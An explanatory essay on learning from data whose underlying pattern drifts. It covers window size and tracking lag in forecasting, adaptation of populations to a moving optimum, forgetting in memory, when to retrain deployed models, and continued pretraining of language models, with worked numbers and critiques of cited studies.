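Suppose the true average of some quantity rises by d at every step, and each observation differs from it by random noise with standard deviation s. A forecaster estimates the current average from the mean of the last n observations. Noise contributes s²/n to the expected squared error. The observations are also about n/2 steps old on average, so their mean is too low by about dn/2. Together,

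error = s²/n + (dn/2)².

The first term falls as n grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where the derivative, −s²/n² + d²n/2, equals zero, which gives

n = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, the best window is about 27 observations.

| Observations used | Error from noise | Error from staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |
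| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.005 |

A forecaster who averages 200 observations does no better than one who uses only the latest. With the best window, the typical error (the square root of the total) is 0.24. This error grows with the cube root of the speed of drift, so if drift is eight times as fast, it only doubles. The best window then shrinks to a quarter of its length, about seven observations.

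The result depends on the pattern of change as well as its speed. If the average takes random steps of size 0.01 up or down, many of them cancel out, and the best window is about 173 observations. If the average rises steadily and the forecaster knows this, she can remove the error from old data by fitting a sloping line instead of taking a mean. However, the error from noise is then about four times as large for the same window, and the line overshoots when the trend turns.

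### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

The same cube root appears in learning theory. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) summarize work from the early 1990s, including a 1992 paper by Peter Bartlett, on classifiers whose data drift. In this work, Δ is the most that the probability of any event can change in one step. The VC dimension ν measures how flexible the learner's rules are. It is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane.

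Training on the last r examples gives an error from noise of order √(ν/r) and an error from drift of order rΔ, where ν is the VC dimension of the set of rules and Δ is the drift per example. The best r is proportional to (ν/Δ²)^(1/3). The resulting error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3), and theorists have shown that no method can guarantee a better rate. At the same speed of drift, a set of rules with eight times the VC dimension therefore needs a window twice as long and has twice the error. This favours simple models when drift is fast, but only up to a point, because these errors are relative to the best rule in the set, and the best simple rule may be poor.

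To use these formulas, a learner has to know Δ, and she seldom does. Mazzetto and Upfal's method avoids this:

1. Start with only the latest observation, so that r = 1.
2. Compare the estimates from the latest r and the latest 2r observations.
3. If they differ by no more than four times the limit on the error from noise with r observations, double r and compare again.
4. Otherwise, stop and use the latest r observations.

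For a classifier, the method compares the error rate of every rule in the set on both windows and uses the largest difference. It works because doubling the window always reduces the noise, while the staleness can grow by no more than the difference between the two windows. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that if the observations are independent, the error is at most a constant factor above the best limit the theory gives for any fixed window.

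A constant factor can still be large. In the example above, a simplified version of the rule, with 1/√r as the limit on noise, would usually stop at 128 observations, nearly five times the best number. The typical error would be about 0.64 instead of 0.24. The rule allows large differences so that chance rarely stops it too early, but this also makes it react late to slow drift.

### What pooled data lose

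When the rule that links inputs to outcomes changes, pooling old data with new can hide most of the information an input carries about the outcome. Suppose an input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and always determines the outcome, but the rule is reversed for a quarter of the time. Within each period, the input carries 1 bit of information about the outcome. In the pooled data it carries only 0.19 bits, because the same input leads to one outcome in three quarters of the examples and to the other outcome in the remaining quarter.

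*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* used an artificial stream whose rule changed after every 50 examples, and this stream lost its pooled information in the same way. When either the inputs or the outcomes keep their overall frequencies, mutual information is convex, so pooled data are never more informative than the separate periods are on average. If both change, pooling can help. For example, if a kiosk sells ice cream every day in a hot July and never in a cold January, its owner can learn nothing about the effect of temperature from either month alone, but a good deal from both.

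The paper also tested windows on 24 real and partly real streams, such as electricity prices and insect sensor readings, by retraining decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, after every 50 examples. Trees trained on the last 500 examples had an average rank of 5.2 among the methods tested, where lower is better, compared with 7 for trees trained on all past examples. On three of the largest streams, however, computing limits reduced the full history to a sample of 10,000 examples.

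A window discards all old examples, including those that are still correct. If spammers change how they advertise medicines but not how they advertise watches, only the old messages about medicines become misleading. The paper's method therefore lets the tree split on the date as well as on the inputs. Where the date separates the labels better than any input does, the method drops old examples whose labels no longer resemble recent ones and keeps the others. On an artificial stream where only the rule changes, this raised an ordinary tree's agreement with the true labels from 0.38 to 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers had also tuned the method on that type of stream, so the test favoured it. The gain was smaller on the real streams, where the method's average rank was 4.8 with the last 500 examples, against 5.2 for the ordinary trees.

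### The lag behind a moving target

Many learners keep no window at all. They store one estimate and correct part of its error at each step. Suppose a bakery's demand grows by two loaves a day, and each evening the baker moves her forecast a tenth of the way towards the day's demand. If the target moves by k per step and the learner closes a fraction a of the gap, then

next gap = (1 − a) × gap + k.

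The gap stops changing when a × gap = k, so the tracking lag is

lag = k/a.

The baker's forecast ends up 20 loaves too low. From then on it rises by two loaves a day, as fast as demand, so it stays 20 loaves too low. A model that changes as fast as the world may therefore still be well behind it.

A larger a shortens the lag but makes the forecast follow the noise. With independent noise, the expected squared error is

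s² × a/(2 − a) + (k/a)².

With s = 1 and k = 0.01, the best a is about 0.07 and the error is 0.057, almost the same as with the best window, which is 27 observations long. Both methods involve the same tradeoff, because making a small correction at each step averages over a long past.

### Populations that follow a moving optimum

A population under selection behaves much like the baker's forecast. Suppose the best body size for a species increases steadily as the climate changes. At first the animals are well adapted, so selection is weak and their average size hardly changes. As the gap between the average and the best size widens, selection gets stronger, until the average increases as fast as the best size. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed this model in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended it in 1995.

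If survival falls off in a bell curve on either side of the optimum, each generation closes a fraction V_G/V of the gap, where V_G is the additive heritable part of the trait's variance and V is the trait's total variance plus the square of the bell curve's width. The lag is therefore kV/V_G, so more heritable variation shortens it. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* takes this result from Lynch and Lande.

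The baker can stay 20 loaves behind for ever, but a population can't survive an unlimited lag. Let R be the factor by which it would grow in each generation if its average were at the optimum. At a given lag, it grows by R × exp(−lag²/2V), which falls below 1 once the lag exceeds √(2V ln R). The critical rate of change is the speed at which the lag settles at exactly that value:

critical rate = (V_G/V) × √(2V ln R).

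If the trait is measured in standard deviations, with V_G = 0.4, V = 25 and R = 1.5, the population closes 1.6% of its gap to the optimum each generation. When the optimum moves by 0.02 standard deviations per generation, the population trails by 1.25 standard deviations and can still grow. The critical rate is 0.072 standard deviations per generation. At 0.08, the lag would settle at 5 standard deviations, where the population shrinks by 9% per generation.

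Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, contrast steady change with a single sudden change. After a sudden change, a population can shrink for a while and recover as it approaches the new optimum. Under steady change, it must be able to grow at all times because the optimum keeps moving. If it dies out, it usually still has plenty of genetic variation, but by then even its best-adapted members do badly.

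Weak selection can be more dangerous than strong selection in this model. If V rises from 25 to 100 in the example, each error does less harm, but the population corrects it more slowly, and the critical rate falls from 0.072 to 0.036. Very strong selection is dangerous too, because it kills many animals even when the average is at the optimum. But populations under weak selection tend to keep more genetic variation, which may compensate. In large populations, the variation can grow up to fourfold once the optimum starts moving, though this may come too late if the change is fast.

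### Estimates of the critical rate

Biologists used models of this kind to derive a rule of thumb that populations can't sustain more than about 0.1 standard deviations of change per generation. Kopp and Matuszewski think it is probably correct as a rough guide. Faster change does occur, but with heavy mortality. In one drought, the average beak size of a population of Darwin's finches grew by 0.66 standard deviations while 85% of the birds died.

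Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, put the limit lower, at 2 to 4% of a standard deviation per generation. They simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals and drew most of their characteristics from surveys of wild species. The optimum stayed fixed for 10,000 generations and then began to move. Half the populations were extinct within 141 generations, and only 5% survived all 240,000 generations of the test. The survivors' median rate of change was 3.1% per generation. They also received about twice as much new variation from mutation as the others, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 1.9%.

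The 5% is weak evidence about the prospects of wild species, because it depends on the range of speeds the researchers chose, many of them very high. The median among survivors isn't strictly a maximum, since some of them could probably have followed a faster optimum. As a check, Pagel and colleagues calculated the critical rate from Bürger and Lynch's theory and got a median of 2.2%, which is oddly low because the same populations had survived a median rate of 3.1%. Their printed formula omits the factor of 2 that appears under the square root in the derivation above. If their calculation omitted it too, the corrected figure is also 3.1%.

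Applying the model to real animals is harder, because nobody observes the optimum directly. Great tits in the Netherlands need to time their laying so that their chicks hatch when caterpillars are most abundant. According to a study that Kopp and Matuszewski describe, even mild warming would move the best laying date at close to the critical rate. The birds also lay earlier in warm springs without any genetic change, which reduces how fast they must evolve to keep up. A model that included this response gave the implausible result that faster warming would help the birds survive. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* reports that selection on seasonal timing in the populations it covers stayed away from zero and showed no trend over the years. Populations that trail their optimum by a constant lag would be expected to show this pattern.

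### Genomes that alternate between two environments

The moving optimum never returns to an earlier value, but where old conditions return, a learner benefits from what it has retained about them. In *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments*, Guttenberg (2021) simulated populations of 200 organisms, each with a genome of 50 sites that could be 0 or 1. Each environment consisted of a random target and a random set of sites that mattered, on average 10 of the 50 in the main version. Fitness was 1 plus the number of those sites that matched the target.

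Each population adapted to a first environment, which Guttenberg didn't measure, then spent 200 generations in environment 1 and 200 in environment 2. The results from 5,000 runs with different targets gave the mutual information between the genomes and each environment. Information about the current environment rose roughly as

A × (1 − exp(−t/λ₊)),

quickly at first and then levelling off at A. Once the environment had changed, information about the old one fell roughly as A × exp(−t/λ₋). The time constants λ₊ and λ₋ are large when gain and loss are slow.

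Mutation erases some of the information, and selection for the new environment overwrites sites that mattered in the old one. Larger populations learned faster and lost information more slowly, since they hold many copies of each genome. When more sites mattered, learning took longer and overwriting was more common.

If the two environments alternate in quick succession, each is absent half the time. The gain while it is present then balances the loss while it is absent when the population holds

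A / (1 + λ₊/λ₋)

bits about each. If learning is three times as fast as loss, this is three quarters of A for each environment, and 1.5 A in total. A population that switches back and forth then holds more information than one that adapts fully to a single environment. If loss is three times as fast as learning, it holds only half of A in total, and each switch destroys more than the population has time to learn. The two cases meet where the time constants are equal.

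The simulations confirmed that there is such a crossover, but not exactly where the formula predicts. As Guttenberg raised the mutation rate, the time constants became equal at 4.8 mutations per genome per generation, but rapid switching remained beneficial up to 6.3. For the share of sites that mattered, the two values were 29% and 42%. The mismatch was larger for population size, where the formula predicted that switching would start to help at 90 organisms but it already helped at about 40. In all three tests, rapid switching was beneficial over a wider range than the formula predicts. Guttenberg suggests that fluctuations may also change a population's structure in ways that help it learn, an effect that a model with two constant rates leaves out.

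The simple curve also depends on how much each correction raises fitness. In another version, fitness fell exponentially with the number of mismatches. Correcting one of five mismatches raised fitness by 5%, while correcting the last one raised it by 24%. Information grew slowly at first and then accelerated, so no single time constant describes its growth.

### Forgetting and faster learning

In 1991 the psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued that human forgetting suits a world in which old information gradually stops being needed. They examined words in *New York Times* headlines, words adults said to young children, and the senders of Anderson's email. In each case, the longer a word or sender had been absent, the less likely it was to appear on a given day. This likelihood fell roughly as a power of the time since the last appearance, as human memory typically does.

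Under a power law, the chance falls by the same proportion between days 1 and 2 as between days 50 and 100. A mixture of short-lived and lasting topics produces this kind of curve. A name that was in the news yesterday may belong to a passing story, but one that still appears after months probably belongs to a lasting one.

Anderson treated remembering as a search that takes time. If checking a memory takes a tenth of a second and saves five seconds when the memory is needed, the check is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it exceeds 2%. On this view, a memory should become harder to retrieve as it becomes less likely to be needed. The matching curves fit the theory but don't prove it, because forgetting might follow the same curve for other reasons, such as interference between similar memories. The three sources also come from modern life, so they can't show what conditions human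 memory evolved to handle.

People can also adjust how quickly they learn. In a 2007 experiment by Timothy Behrens and colleagues, volunteers repeatedly chose between a blue and a green option. In the stable part, blue was correct in 75% of trials throughout. In the volatile part, the better colour was correct in 80% of trials, but it switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. The volunteers gave recent outcomes more weight in the volatile part, as an ideal statistical learner would.

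Suppose a learner is estimating how often blue is correct, and the true figure swaps between 80% and 20% every 30 or 40 trials. If she closes 5% of the gap after each trial, her estimate takes about 14 trials to fall below 50% after a drop, a large part of the time before the next swap. If she closes 20%, it takes about four. But her estimate then also varies by about 13 percentage points when the true figure is constant, compared with 6 at the slower rate. She can't tell from one surprising result whether the odds have changed or she was unlucky, so the right rate depends on how often the odds have changed before.

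### When to retrain

Engineers who refit a model from time to time have to weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of staleness. Suppose each retraining costs C, and losses from the model's age grow by r per day for every day since the last one. Retraining every T days costs C/T + rT/2 per day on average, which is smallest when

T = √(2C/r).

If retraining costs £2,000 and the daily loss grows by £10 each day, retraining every 20 days minimises the total cost, at an average of £200 a day. If retraining costs four times as much, the best interval doubles.

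A fixed retraining interval suits steady drift. When drift comes in bursts, retraining only after a signal may be more efficient. For that signal, Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between recent inputs and the inputs at the last retraining. The trigger fires when the divergence exceeds its moving average by more than twice its recent standard deviation. The title refers to an analogy with physics, in which retraining is like the work needed to reduce entropy, but the experiments don't measure entropy production, and the trigger needs only the divergence.

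Shikhman compared this with retraining a simple classifier at every step.

| Data | Log loss, retrained at every step | Log loss, retrained on a signal | Retrainings, as a share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| Direction of US share prices | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

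On the first three collections, using the signal avoided most of the retraining with almost no drop in accuracy. The result for share prices means little. These losses appear to use natural logarithms, in which case always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693, lower than that of either version. Shikhman also didn't test retraining the same number of times at regular intervals, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal improved the timing.

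On the heartbeat recordings, the loss was two and a half times as high as with constant retraining. Shikhman attributes this to changes in the link between inputs and diagnoses that could not be seen in the inputs alone. The trigger can also miss a long, smooth drift because of the tracking lag. If the divergence rises steadily, its moving average rises at the same rate and trails it by a constant amount. The recent standard deviation settles at that same amount, so the ratio approaches 1 and stays below the threshold of 2. The trigger still responds to jumps and to the beginning of a drift.

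Retraining can also do harm. *Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a faulty sensor that randomizes 80% of the labels in one batch. The model's measured accuracy collapses although the world hasn't changed, and a system that automatically retrains on the new batch replaces a good model with a bad one. The paper recommends diagnosing the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, which in this case is to discard the batch.

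### Updating a language model

Training a large language model from scratch is too expensive to repeat every few weeks. Developers can instead keep training an existing model on newer text, which researchers call continued pretraining. The main worry is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses what it learned before. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested continued pretraining in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, using six openly available models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after its cutoff, then asked it questions drawn from daily news.

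Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff. The average gain across all six was 4.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and the largest was 9 points. Five models also improved on events from before the cutoff, by 2.7 points on average across the six, probably because the training repeated much of the old material. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in each new collection were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier collections. Average scores on 13 general tests, such as science questions and simple arithmetic, changed by less than one point.

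It is less clear how much the models learned about particular events. Öncel and colleagues also tested them on news published after the new training text ended, and the average gain was still 2.8 points. The models could not have read about those events, so much of the improvement may come from more recent background knowledge or from getting better at this kind of question.

Averages also hide losses on individual questions. The table covers true-or-false questions about events before each model's cutoff, and gives the share of all questions whose answer changed.

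| Model | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Net change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 26.0% | 9.3% | +16.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0% | 12.3% | +7.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7% | 13.1% | +7.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 10.4% | +3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 8.5% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7% | 10.2% | −2.5 |

Across 191 comparisons, which also covered newer events and other training settings, the models lost about 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Öncel and colleagues attribute this to networks storing facts in overlapping sets of weights, so that adding a new fact disturbs old ones. Guessing probably accounts for part of the loss. If training only changes a model's guesses on some true-or-false questions, about as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The 0.6 may therefore overstate how much knowledge the models lost.

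The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, works much like the fraction a in the baker's forecast. At very low rates the models learned little. At the highest rates losses nearly equaled the gains, and in two models exceeded them. Intermediate rates gave the best balance. Most of the improvement came in the first third of training, so Öncel and colleagues recommend short updates at regular intervals.

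They also tried low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. With enough of these numbers, it worked as well as full training. A developer who needs the old answers again can remove the added numbers to get back the original model.
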